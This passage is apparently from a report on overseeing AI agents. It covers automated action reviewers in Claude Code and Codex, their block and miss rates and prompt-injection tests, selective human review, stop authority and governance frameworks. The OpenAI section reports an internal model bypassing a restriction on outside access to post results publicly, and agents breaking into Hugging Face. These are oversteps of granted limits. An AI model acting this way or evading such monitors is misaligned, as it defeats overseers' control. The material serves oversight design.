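Reversible actions let a company correct a mistake if someone finds it in time. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Caper, a system that uses reversibility to improve the approval decision itself. Caper saves a copy of the agent's working environment, runs the proposed command, and gives a reviewing model a short report of what changed. If the model rejects the command, Caper restores the saved copy. In one test, the user asked for a database migration, a routine change to a database's structure,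 but the command also deleted three tables. The report showed that the database had shrunk from 32 to 20 kilobytes, so the reviewing model blocked the command. The agent then made a backup and ran only the migration.

The trial run adds only about half a second to each allowed command. But rolling back restores only the saved environment and can't recall a sent letter or a leaked password. Wu and colleagues therefore disconnect the environment from the network while the command runs. The insurer's 15-minute delay on emails serves a similar purpose, because it gives a clerk time to cancel an email before it goes out.

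Some actions are so rarely legitimate for an agent that a company can forbid them outright. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code says administrators can set rules that block an action before any reviewer considers it, and users can't override them. It also describes softer blocks, which a user can lift by asking for the exact action. For example, "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise an agent to overwrite a project's stored history; the user must request the specific command that would do it.

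Willison, the developer who asked for independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims, prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. This is the safest arrangement for many tasks, but it isn't possible for the insurer's agent, which has to change customer records. The limits on that agent would prevent a mass deletion, but they wouldn't stop it from giving one customer another customer's address.

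### How auto mode reviews an action

Auto mode, the automated reviewer in Claude Code, is meant for actions that are sometimes fine and sometimes harmful. According to Anthropic's March article, reading and searching skip review because they change nothing. Edits to files inside the project also skip it, because programmers normally keep earlier versions and can inspect and undo the changes. Narrow rules that a user has written, such as permission to run a code formatter, still apply, but auto mode suspends very broad ones, such as permission to run any Python command.

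The remaining actions go to a classifier, a language model that decides whether to allow or block them. They include most commands, requests to websites, the use of outside services and changes to files elsewhere on the computer. The review has two steps:

1. A fast filter answers only yes or no to the question of whether to block the action. Its instructions are to block when in doubt.
2. If the filter says yes, the model considers the same action again and reasons step by step before it decides.

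Most actions clear the filter, so the slower reasoning costs time and money only where there is some sign of danger.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic leaves these out because an agent can produce persuasive reasons for a bad action, and the classifier did worse in Anthropic's tests when it could read them. The classifier also doesn't read the web pages and files that the agent has read, which protects it from hidden instructions in them. But this also means that, for example, if the agent tries to cancel a computing job, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or invented it.

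When an action is blocked, the agent receives the reason and normally looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code returns to asking the user for approval. If no user is present, it ends the session.

Wrongful blocks often have a common cause, so three in a row are more likely than the one in 16 million (0.004³) expected if each occurred independently at a rate of 0.4%. If a classifier has no information that a storage server belongs to the company, it may block every attempt to use it. According to Anthropic's documentation, repeated blocks for one destination usually mean that such information is missing. The person who takes over must then determine whether the agent is overreaching or the classifier is missing information. This is harder than deciding whether to click "allow", but it should come up much less often.

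### The error rates from March 2026

When Anthropic introduced auto mode, it tested the reviewer on 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary use of Claude Code. The reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of them. Anthropic also tested it on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and it missed 17%, or about nine.

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, ten of them dangerous. At these two rates, auto mode would block about eight of the dangerous actions and miss two, and it would wrongly block about 40 of the 9,990 safe ones. Only about one in six blocked actions would be dangerous, so a user who looked at a few of them might conclude that the reviewer was far too strict, even though it had stopped most of the dangerous actions.

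Anthropic also published the error rates of the fast filter alone, which was wrong about 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of the overreaching ones. Applied to the same 10,000 actions, they show what the slower second step changes:

| | Fast filter alone | Both steps |
|---|---|---|
| Sound actions wrongly blocked | 849 | 40 |
| Dangerous actions let through | 0.7 | 1.7 |

The second step prevents about 800 wrongful blocks but lets through roughly one more dangerous action. This is reasonable if the action overwrites an afternoon's work, but not if it could delete the insurer's customer records. A company whose agent could delete such records might prefer the stricter filter, or deny the agent access to them.

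The published 0.4% rate is more reliable than the miss rate because it is based on 10,000 cases rather than 52. Its margin of error is about 0.1 percentage points, while the 95% interval for the miss rate runs from about 9% to 30% (using Wilson's method, which suits small samples). In the example, auto mode might therefore let through anywhere from one to three dangerous actions.

The interval also reflects only sampling error. Anthropic collected the 52 cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. The sample therefore leaves out overreaching actions that nobody noticed, which may be the ones a reviewer is most likely to miss too. Anthropic's employees may also use the agent differently from an insurer's. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had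 agreed to, so better detection of dangerous commands would not prevent these errors.

### Results from other tests

Anthropic has since published several more results, some from outside firms. They measure different things, so the numbers don't show a trend:

| Test | What the classifier had to stop | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026, Anthropic's own cases | 52 real actions in which the agent overstepped | 17% |
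| March 2026, Anthropic's own cases | 1,000 artificial attempts to send data to outsiders | 5.7% |
| August 2026, with Apollo Research, an AI safety company | Artificial attacks inserted into records of real coding work | 12%, then 7% after changes |
| August 2026, the experiment with 1,053 testers | Clearly dangerous commands shown to the testers | 11% |

Auto mode's 17% and 7% figures don't show an improvement, because the first is for an agent's own excesses and the second is for attacks that someone designed. Only the two Apollo figures show a change on the same material. Apollo gave Anthropic some of the successful attacks and withheld others. After Anthropic revised the classifier, auto mode caught about half of the withheld attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. This is decent evidence that the improvement extends beyond the examples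 Anthropic studied, though it doesn't give a miss rate for ordinary work.

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs, a testing company, to try 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three recent Claude models in auto mode. However, only 0.09% succeeded on average when the latest models ran without auto mode, so the result mainly reflects the models' own resistance to these attacks and shows little about how much protection the reviewer adds.

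### The comparison of flagged sessions

All of these tests measure the reviewer on cases that somebody selected or made up. For evidence from real work, Anthropic looked at Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, from customers who had agreed to the use of their data. A model then graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10, where deleting rows from a live database would score 7. It also graded how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action.

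Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm of severity 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was higher with manual approval at every level of severity.

Auto mode may not have caused the lower rate, because users chose which mode to work in. Some return to manual approval for their riskiest tasks. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an engineer at the payroll company Gusto describes doing so whenever an agent works on live infrastructure. If many users do the same, manual sessions will contain more serious damage even if people and auto mode are equally good reviewers. We would then expect a smaller gap for minor harm, but this is hard to check because Anthropic published exact figures only for severity 7 and above.

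The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't report what share of sessions its system flagged in each mode. If the system flagged 1,000 of 100,000 manual sessions and 3,000 of 100,000 auto mode sessions, the same percentages would mean 63 harmful manual sessions and 72 harmful auto mode sessions, so auto mode would have the worse record. With other flagging rates, auto mode could have the better record. Outsiders also can't calculate a margin of error without the number of flagged sessions.

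Other differences may bias the comparison in favour of manual approval. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode. If auto mode sessions are also longer overall, each contains more actions that could cause harm, which would make auto mode's lower rate more impressive.

A company could compare the two modes more reliably by randomly assigning similar tasks to them and having people grade the outcomes without knowing which mode produced them. Even a large insurer might need many months to do this, because serious harm is rare. The existing comparison is some evidence that automated review does not make ordinary use much more dangerous, but it is too weak to show that switching an existing team to auto mode would cut serious harm by more than half.

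### Auto-review in Codex

OpenAI released a similar reviewer, Auto-review, for Codex in April 2026. Codex normally works in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited access to files and internet addresses. Previously, the user had to approve each request to act outside the sandbox, but now a second agent can decide instead. OpenAI's product documentation, *Auto-review*, stresses that the agent replaces the reviewer and doesn't extend the sandbox.

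*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect of auto-review with 10,000 actions from use of Codex inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and needed no approval. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue in four of the seven cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three, so users had to answer three requests instead of 720.

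That reduction comes entirely from Auto-review, since actions inside the sandbox already didn't need the user's approval. The number of requests still depends on where the sandbox's boundary lies. OpenAI advises companies that get too many requests to improve the boundary first, for example by giving the agent a folder for temporary files, instead of teaching the reviewer to approve one harmless request after another.

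| | Auto mode in Claude Code | Auto-review in Codex |
|---|---|---|
| What passes without review | Reading, searching, edits inside the project and actions under narrow user rules | Whatever the sandbox and the user's rules already permit |
| What the reviewer reads | The user's messages and the agent's actions | Also the agent's visible messages and the results of its actions |
| When repeated blocks stop the agent | Three in a row, or 20 in a session | Three in a row, or ten of the last 50 reviews |
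| Published miss rate for overreach | 17% of 52 real actions | 9.7% of artificial cases |

The last row doesn't show that Auto-review is better, because artificial cases may be easier to recognise. The difference in what the reviewers read reflects a disagreement about design. Auto-review can use the results of earlier actions to check a claim and look up missing information itself. But it has to read text that could mislead it, which Anthropic's design is meant to avoid.

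Trębacz and colleagues also report that Auto-review approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved. They present this as a measure of usability, and it is a good one, since few people would keep a reviewer that constantly interrupts them. The figure isn't evidence of safety, because users approve nearly everything and some of the approvals in the sample were probably mistakes.

The Trajectory Labs test also included OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Attacks succeeded in 19.03% of attempts when the model had full access and in 5.83% with Auto-review. The test is a poor basis for ranking the two companies because Anthropic paid for it and reports that OpenAI has since released a new version. But the results suggest that an automated reviewer can prevent a substantial share of attacks when the model itself is more vulnerable.

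### How companies use automated review

Auto mode began as a research preview for business teams, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that it is now the default on every plan. Anthropic has announced that auto mode will also become the default in most of its other Claude apps, so people who have never written a program will start to rely on it.

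Vorwerck's article for Anthropic describes three companies that use auto mode, and all three combine it with other limits. Engineers at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, forbid the most dangerous deletion commands. Their agents run experiments overnight and leave proposed changes for people to review in the morning. Gusto routes agents' connections to other services through a central system that restricts what they can do. The healthcare company Garner Health gave Claude Code to all 550 employees. Its platform engineering manager has set auto mode not to approve emails or chat messages, because he doesn't want an agent to speak for him.

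A vendor chose to present these customers, so their satisfaction shows little about companies that tried auto mode and gave up. At Gusto, about 10% of recorded sessions included a block. Wrongful blocks alone could produce that figure, although Anthropic considers it evidence that the classifier is useful. If auto mode wrongly blocks 0.4% of sound actions, a session with 26 sound actions has about a 10% chance of at least one block. Gusto would have to examine the blocked actions to find out how many were harmful.

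Automated review may also shift checking to a later stage. Anthropic reports that business users of auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests. Somebody still has to review that code before it goes into service. If a team's reviewers were already fully occupied, 25% more changes would leave them a fifth less time for each (1/1.25 = 0.8). The company has then replaced hundreds of hurried approvals with fewer but important reviews, which is probably an improvement, but only if it gives the reviewers enough time.

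### Objections to automated review

Most of the evidence comes from the companies that sell the products. Outside firms ran some of the tests, but Anthropic arranged them and chose what to publish. Independent researchers can't easily examine auto mode by itself. *Ajar* (2026), which compares defences for AI agents, notes that Anthropic hasn't released the source code or made the classifier available separately. The paper had to test auto mode inside Claude Code, where the agent sometimes didn't propose the action being tested. Codex's Auto-review is open source, so outsiders can at least read its rules.

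Independent results are much less favourable. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions it should have blocked when requests were written to leave the target or scope of an action unclear. The paper attributes the less favourable result to a workload fundamentally different from Anthropic's.

*Shall We Approve?* also tested auto mode, on tasks designed to lead an agent into harm. With auto mode, 14.8% of the tasks in one set ended in harm, compared with 10.0% when the researchers replaced its classifier with Caper. In a second set, where a command's wording didn't reveal what it would do, the figures were 62.7% and 6.9%. These percentages measure how often tasks ended in harm, not how often the classifier missed a dangerous action. The researchers built Caper and the second set of tasks themselves, and they ran auto mode's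 classifier on an OpenAI model instead of Anthropic's, so the exact numbers may not apply to the product that customers use. But the large gap in the second set supports the general point that a reviewer, whether software or a person, needs to know what an action will do.

Another objection is that the agent and its reviewer may make the same mistakes. In March 2026 both were Claude models. Suppose the insurer has a live database with "test" in its name, left over from an old project. An agent that relies on the name may try to empty the database, and a reviewer that has only the same name to judge from may approve the deletion. Adding a third model with the same information wouldn't help much. An employee who remembers the old project would stop the deletion, but only if someone asked her.

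OpenAI responds by separating the roles. The agent's training rewards it for finishing the task, so it may treat an approval as an obstacle, while the reviewer only has to judge whether the action should go ahead. This helps with errors caused by the agent's push to finish, but not with those caused by a misleading name. The measured size of the problem also depends on how companies test for it. Because the 52 overreaching actions were real choices by Claude, the 17% includes mistakes that the agent and reviewer share. Artificial cases may leave out these shared mistakes, since an agent might never have made those choices. A company that uses two models from the same developer should therefore give more weight to tests on its own agent's real mistakes.

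Trębacz and colleagues add that Auto-review does not protect against a model that strategically hides its intentions, because it could make a harmful request look harmless. They recommend other kinds of monitoring for that risk. Their reviewer is meant for agents that make mistakes or receive bad instructions, and nearly all the published tests cover these cases.

Automated review also makes it less clear who is responsible. If a handler approves a deletion, her name is in the record. If auto mode allows it, the user may never have known, the administrator wrote general rules months earlier, and the vendor warned that its classifier makes mistakes. The Gusto engineer tells Vorwerck that "you're still responsible for what happens", which is fair in his case because he checks each action on live systems himself. It would be less fair to a clerk at the insurer who started work in a default mode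 she had never heard of.

The clerk doesn't meet Sterz and colleagues' conditions for responsibility, since she didn't know about the action and had no opportunity to stop it. The people who gave the agent access to the database and decided which actions it could take without asking did have a choice. The insurer can record their names, the reasons for each exception and the date of the next check. It could then trace a wrongful deletion to a decision that someone had time to consider. This arguably provides better accountability than a handler's click on the 200th permission box of the day.

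In its August announcement, Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves, rather than rely on auto mode, for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that a business depends on. Claude Code lets a company set rules that require a person's approval for particular actions even in auto mode. The insurer could require approval whenever the agent proposes to change the structure of the customer database. If that happens twice a month, a database engineer can spend half an hour on each proposal, provided the insurer gives her the time and the authority to reject it.

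## Redesigned human review and the authority to stop a system

The database engineer who reviews two proposals a month is more likely to catch a mistake than the handler who answers 300 permission boxes a day. Several plans for better oversight are meant to create more jobs like the engineer's. Others would have people watch a running system and interrupt it, or give someone in the organisation the authority to shut it down.

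### Choosing which cases a person reviews

In selective review, people examine only the cases with the highest stakes or the greatest uncertainty. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) recommends a version of this for AI agents in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The framework lists four kinds of action that may need a person's approval: high-stakes actions such as editing sensitive data, irreversible ones such as making a payment, unusual ones such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median, and any others that users want to approve themselves.

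Requiring approval only for irreversible actions could remove most approval requests. For Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a Claude model classified nearly a million actions by customers' agents, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, a company would need about eight approvals per 1,000 actions. But reversible actions can also do harm. An agent could wrongly change 500 customers' addresses before anyone noticed the first mistake, and by then some letters would have gone to the wrong house.

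Many developers want this kind of arrangement. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers asked for limits, a view of what the agent is doing, or actions that people can undo in 59% of the answers about giving agents more autonomy. One developer wanted to decide what the agent could access or delete "without having to supervise every action". Developers who found monitoring and interruptions more demanding also agreed more strongly that they approved code they didn't fully understand.

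The same programmer may want to oversee some files much more strictly than others. *Hedwig* (2026) therefore proposes an agent that learns from the user's reactions when to ask for approval. This is convenient but risky as a safeguard, because a user who approves everything out of fatigue would teach the agent to ask less often.

People also tend to dislike having to review everything. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, experts in psychology and computer science had 20 minutes to check an AI's grades for 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every grade and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier when they concentrated on borderline answers or on the AI's known weaknesses. These were opinions from small workshops, so they don't show which approach finds more errors.

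Choosing cases for review by uncertainty can miss wrong decisions in which the software reports high confidence. The loan software that missed the electrician's main account would probably have reported high confidence in its refusal, since his income looked far too low. A bank that sent only uncertain cases to its officers would then never show them his file. Choosing cases by what is at stake works better here, because the bank knows before any calculation that refusing a £12,000 loan matters more than refusing a £50 overdraft.

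### Changing how people review

A reviewer with fewer cases has time to form her own view. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that she record her decision before she sees the agent's recommendation, so that it can't anchor her judgement.

This measure has some experimental support. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, had 199 people make decisions with a simulated AI. Some had to decide before they saw its suggestion, while others had to wait for the suggestion or ask for it. Together, these designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions compared with ordinary explanations. But participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced this reliance most, so a company that chose its review screen by staff satisfaction could easily pick a weaker safeguard.

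Having reviewers decide before they see the software's answer also saves no time. If a proper look at a loan application takes 20 minutes, the officer still needs all 20. This method suits decision approval better than action approval. A claims handler can decide on her own whether to pay a claim, but a programmer can't easily work out in advance which command an agent should run.

Companies can also require reviewers to give reasons for agreeing as well as for refusing. If a bank asks for a written explanation only when an officer overrides the software, agreeing becomes easier. IMDA suggests that companies require a written justification before a reviewer approves or rejects a high-risk action. The evidence that this helps is indirect. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found less automation bias in a simulated flight task among people who had to answer for their accuracy or overall performance.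 Their experiment didn't test written reasons in daily work, where staff may soon paste the same sentence into every file.

Mitchell and colleagues also propose rotation between tasks, enforced breaks and shared shifts. These seem sensible but need testing, because a plausible remedy for fatigue can make no difference. In England's breast screening programme, where two people read each mammogram, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues (2016) had some pairs read their batches in opposite orders so that they would tire on different scans. In a trial with nearly 1.2 million women, this did not significantly increase the number of cancers found. The trial changed the order of work and didn't test rotation.

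Regular practice without AI is also a proposal that has yet to be tested on people who oversee agents. At the hypothetical home insurer, each handler could assess claims entirely by hand for one day a month, which would take about 5% of her working time. The insurer could then compare her unaided decisions with those she makes on other days. IMDA adds that staff may need these skills to take over the work if an agent fails.

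Mitchell and colleagues would also separate the reviewer from anyone who benefits when the output is approved. An insurer can do this by giving processing targets to one team and having another review rejections. A programmer who reviews her own coding agent's actions also benefits from approving them, so someone else would have to review the riskiest ones.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking reviewers' alertness by tracking whether reviewers spend less time per case, or stop asking for further information when the stakes rise. The second measure is their own new proposal. Reviewers who miss cases planted as a test could be given a break or retraining. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could reuse the data in performance appraisals.

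### Watching a running system

The EDPS considers oversight of a running system potentially the most consequential kind, because a person can still intervene before the output takes effect. Anthropic's study measures how far Claude Code users move towards this kind of oversight as they gain experience:

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent ran with full automatic approval | About 20% (fewer than 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
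| Turns in which the user interrupted the agent | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

A turn runs from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. Anthropic concludes that experienced users haven't given up oversight.

Other explanations are also possible. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction, and people who stay for 750 sessions may have been different from the start. The default settings at the time also pushed new users towards approving each action.

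As in the survey by Wu and colleagues, users often interrupted for reasons other than safety, so the interruption rate does not measure how often they caught safety problems. They most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), or because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%).

Watching agents also gets harder as they work for longer, because few people will watch a screen closely for 45 minutes. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in about three months. Among agents that customers had built themselves, humans were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, and Anthropic thinks its method overestimates involvement.

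Agents can also interrupt themselves. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks. This helps when the agent recognises that an instruction is unclear, but not when it misunderstands the instruction and proceeds without asking. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not stop at the right moments.

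Anthropic argues from these findings that governments should not require people to approve every action an agent takes, because this would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. The company benefits commercially from fewer interruptions, but the evidence on repeated prompts supports its argument. Anthropic proposes judging oversight instead by whether people are in a position to monitor and intervene effectively. That standard needs a test, because without one a company could claim to meet it by giving a stop button to a user who isn't paying attention.

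### OpenAI's pause of an internal model

Software can monitor an AI model for longer than a person can, and alert someone when something looks wrong. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes how the company adopted such monitoring after problems with a model built to work alone for long periods. During limited internal use, the model sometimes worked around restrictions to finish its task. In one case, OpenAI had told it to share results only on an internal channel, but it got past a restriction on outside access and posted them publicly.

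OpenAI's existing controls mostly judged one action at a time. The company found that every step in a series could look acceptable and the series could still lead to a result that nobody would have approved. A user asked to approve each step would have the same difficulty, however carefully she read each permission request.

The company paused access to the model, turned the observed failures into new tests and trained the model to retain instructions better over long tasks. It also added a monitor that tracks the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session. After a pause, the user examines what happened and decides whether the work should continue. The user still has to give approval, but is asked rarely and receives a specific reason and a record of what the agent has done.

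Before restoring limited access, OpenAI recreated some situations where the model had misbehaved. It reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions and that those they missed were all low-severity. It gives no numbers, says that the set was small, and graded the severity itself. One of the "low-severity" cases was a command that would have shut down every process the model was allowed to end if it had not timed out. An investigator of near misses would consider what could have happened, but a company that grades incidents by the damage done will count a lucky escape as minor.

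The account is still useful evidence that a company can stop a valuable system, change it and bring it back in stages. OpenAI reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks after access resumed. But a monitor protects only the systems it covers. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited two further reasons for stronger safeguards: the company's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face in July, and there was early evidence that OpenAI's next model might have critical cyber capabilities.

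Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI then assessed individual workloads before letting them resume, and that a significant number were still paused at the time. OpenAI thus treated restarting as a decision that needed its own evidence. In both cases, though, OpenAI itself decided when to stop, what to fix and when the fix was good enough.

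### Who can stop a system

A claims handler can override one recommendation, but she usually can't switch off the tool, even if it keeps making the same mistake. Someone needs the authority to stop it, and staff need to know who that is. IMDA recommends allocating responsibilities among leaders, product teams, security teams and users. It describes how the accounting firm PwC gives each use of its report-writing agents an owner, who must ensure suitable human oversight.

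A system's named owner may still be unable to stop it. If the owner of the insurer's tool needs consent to pause it from the sales director, who has promised investors faster claims, she has little real authority. She needs to be able to pause the tool first and explain afterwards, and the company mustn't penalise her if the pause later proves unnecessary.

The reviewer also needs a way to stop the agent without disrupting the company too much. If pausing it leaves 1,200 claims a day unprocessed, she will hesitate even with full authority. A partial stop is easier to use. She might block the agent from sending rejection letters but let it keep looking up policies and paying small claims.

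IMDA recommends matching the response to the danger. Low-priority alerts can wait for a scheduled review, while serious ones may halt the agent until a person has assessed them. For a catastrophic failure, a company should have a way to terminate the agent and a fallback for its work. IMDA also suggests that the system refuse an action by default when the human approver can't be reached.

Starting with a small deployment makes a system less disruptive to stop. GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, first gave coding agents only to its own employees, for lower-risk systems and without connections to external tools. It built central logging and further controls before expanding access. If it had found a serious fault in the first phase, stopping the agents would have interrupted only its own developers rather than developers across the whole government.

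### Evidence before adoption

The authority to stop a bad system applies after launch. Green (2022) proposes that government agencies justify a system before adopting it, in two stages. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and show with empirical evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review that justification through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the system only if that process approved it.

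Tests of the algorithm alone don't meet Green's requirement. An analysis published by the European Corporate Governance Institute finds that most oversight rules assess an algorithm's predictions as if no human took part, even where the law requires a human to decide. The home insurer could test the whole arrangement by giving old claims with known answers to the software alone, to handlers alone, and to handlers who see the software's recommendations. If the handlers catch 20% of the software's errors, the committee would know this before launch rather than after a year of wrong rejections.

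Such a test may show that no affordable form of review works. The agency must then either defend the system as automated in practice or not use it. The main advantage of Green's proposal is that an agency can no longer justify a weak system by having a person sign off on its decisions. The main difficulty is that staff may review more carefully in a trial than they do once the work is routine, so the agency would have to repeat the test after adopting the system.

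Green wrote about governments, and his second stage has no exact equivalent in a company, because customers don't vote on an insurer's software. A regulator, a works council or an outside expert panel could review the evidence instead, but it would need the power to refuse approval. The advisory group that looked at Ofqual's grading algorithm had expertise but no such power.

Johann Laux, a legal scholar, starts from the same doubts about reviewers. In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023), he draws on democratic government, which doesn't rely on officials being wise and honest. Constitutions limit terms of office, require officials to give public reasons and let courts overturn decisions. Laux proposes six similar principles for AI oversight, including justification, collective decisions and mandates that expire.

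For the insurer, an expiring mandate could mean that the committee's approval of the claims tool lapses after 12 months unless someone presents new evidence. Under an open-ended approval, the tool would keep running if nobody did anything. Collective decisions need more care because hospital nurses and bank staff often repeat each other's mistakes. Laux's proposal is a set of principles drawn from political theory, and nobody has yet shown in a trial that it improves catch rates.

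Independent audit is part of the same approach, but a New York City law shows how companies can avoid it. Since 2023 the city has required employers to commission and publish independent bias audits of certain automated hiring tools. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18, though some of the others may not have used such tools. The law covers tools that substantially assist or replace discretionary decisions, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. An employer can therefore conclude that its recruiters have enough discretion to put the tool outside the law, even if they never use that discretion.

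The New York audits compare selection rates between groups, so they don't show whether recruiters correct the software. An auditor of human review would have to choose the seeded cases, run the test without warning and report the catch rate to someone other than the system's owner. The company usually pays the auditor, which creates pressure to report a good result. A fixed contract that the owner can't cancel would reduce that pressure.

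Incident reports can reveal errors that nobody thought to test for. IMDA recommends keeping failure records that nobody can delete and giving users a way to report an agent's wrong actions. At the insurer, a person who reads every handler's reports could spot that claims from older flats are being wrongly rejected, and she needs to be able to directly contact the owner who can pause the tool.

### Singapore's framework and BCG's four lanes

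Companies can choose from several ready-made plans, including IMDA's framework, which Singapore launched in January 2026. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the responsible ministry, MDDI, calls it the first comprehensive guide of its kind. IMDA revised the framework in May after comments from more than 60 companies. It is non-binding guidance and treats continuous human oversight of every agent as impractical at scale.

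Mills, Bickford and colleagues (2026), in *AI Risk Management Needs a Better Model*, propose a system for the consultancy BCG. It sorts proposed uses of AI by risk, novelty and whether the company already has suitable safeguards:

| Lane | Example | Expected share of requests | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-service | Summaries of internal meetings | At least 75% | None before the start, but the company records the use |
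| Trust but verify | Extending an existing customer chatbot to a new product | Up to 20% | Quick check of what has changed |
| Strategic review | Drafting credit memos for small-business loans | 5% to 15% | Full review by experts from several departments |
| Prohibited | An agent that changes customer accounts without human approval, using a new model and outside data | Not given | Refused |

The plan could free a lot of time for difficult cases. Suppose a committee spends one hour on each of 400 proposals a year. If 300 go to self-service and 80 still get an hour each, the committee has 16 hours for each of the remaining 20, without extra staff.

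BCG sells advice on responsible AI, so it gains if companies decide their current process needs replacing. Mills and colleagues give no trial results and present the 75% as something that could "conceivably" happen. They may well be right that duplicate reviews drive staff to use AI secretly, but the article doesn't measure how often.

Their prohibited example also contains a loophole. A team whose agent falls into that lane could add a human approval step and argue that the prohibition no longer applies. But if the approver confirmed 300 actions a day, the risk would hardly change. A committee should ask for the approver's expected catch rate before moving such a proposal into a lighter lane.

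The two plans mostly cover different approvals, so a company could use both. Mills and colleagues deal with release approval, while IMDA says more about what happens once an agent is running. IMDA also asks companies to audit their reviewers by tracking how often they override the agent, how quickly they respond and whose decisions differ from everyone else's. None of these figures measures the share of errors that reviewers catch, and a reviewer with unusual figures may be the only one who reads the files.

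One of IMDA's case studies shows how hard it is to reduce approval prompts safely. Tencent's coding agent lets users permanently approve a type of command for a project, which resembles the broad rules that many Claude Code users write. To limit the danger, the agent prompts the user again when a later command of that type looks suspicious, so the protection depends on how well the software recognises suspicious commands.

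### From 5,000 approvals a week to 100

A worked example shows what these measures could achieve together. Suppose a furniture retailer has an agent that answers customer requests. Each week the agent asks staff to approve 5,000 address changes, order cancellations, refunds and account closures. Staff spend 30 seconds on each, or about 42 hours in total. If 50 of these actions are harmful, such as cancelling the wrong customer's order, and staff catch 16% of them, they stop eight and approve the other 42.

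The retailer first stops the agent from closing accounts or paying refunds above £200, so staff handle 170 requests a week by hand, at five minutes each. These include 20 of the 50 harmful ones, and for simplicity we assume that staff avoid those mistakes.

Software then ranks the remaining requests by stakes and unusual features, and sends the top 100 to trained reviewers, who have 20 minutes for each. The other 4,730 go ahead without approval. Suppose the 100 include 20 of the 30 remaining harmful requests, and the reviewers catch 14 (70%) of those 20. Sixteen harmful actions then go ahead, including six that the reviewers missed and ten that they never saw.

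Let h be the number of harmful requests, l the share that the limits prevent, s the share of the rest that the ranking sends to reviewers, and c the catch rate. Then

harmful actions that get through = h(1 − l)(1 − sc)

Here that is 50 × 0.6 × (1 − 2/3 × 0.7), or 16.

| Per week | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Requests that a person approves | 5,000 | 100 |
| Time for each | 30 seconds | 20 minutes |
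| Requests that staff handle by hand | 0 | 170 |
| Harmful actions that limits prevent | 0 | 20 |
| Harmful actions that reviewers stop | 8 | 14 |
| Harmful actions that get through | 42 | 16 |
| Staff hours, including the tests described below | 42 | 61 |

The retailer also needs a rule for when to stop the agent. Its managers decide to tolerate at most 20 harmful actions a week, provided each is small enough to put right. Ten already bypass the reviewers, so the reviewers must catch at least half of the 20 that reach them. To test this, the retailer plants ten harmful requests a week in the reviewers' queue and counts how many they catch every four weeks. If the reviewers catch fewer than 20 of the 40, the agent loses its permission to cancel orders and pay refunds.

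Reviewers with a true catch rate of 70% would fail this test less than 1% of the time, while those with a true rate of 30% would fail it more than 99% of the time. Reviewers with a true rate of exactly 50% would fail about 44% of the time, so the test separates good reviewers from bad ones but is unreliable for those near 50%.

The retailer needs a fallback in place before it adopts a rule for stopping the agent. If the agent handles 600 cancellations and refunds a week, doing them by hand takes 50 hours, which the retailer can cover with temporary staff. Doing all 5,000 requests by hand would take 417 hours, so a rule that stopped the agent entirely would be much harder to follow, and managers would look for reasons to ignore it.

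### Where the redesign could fail

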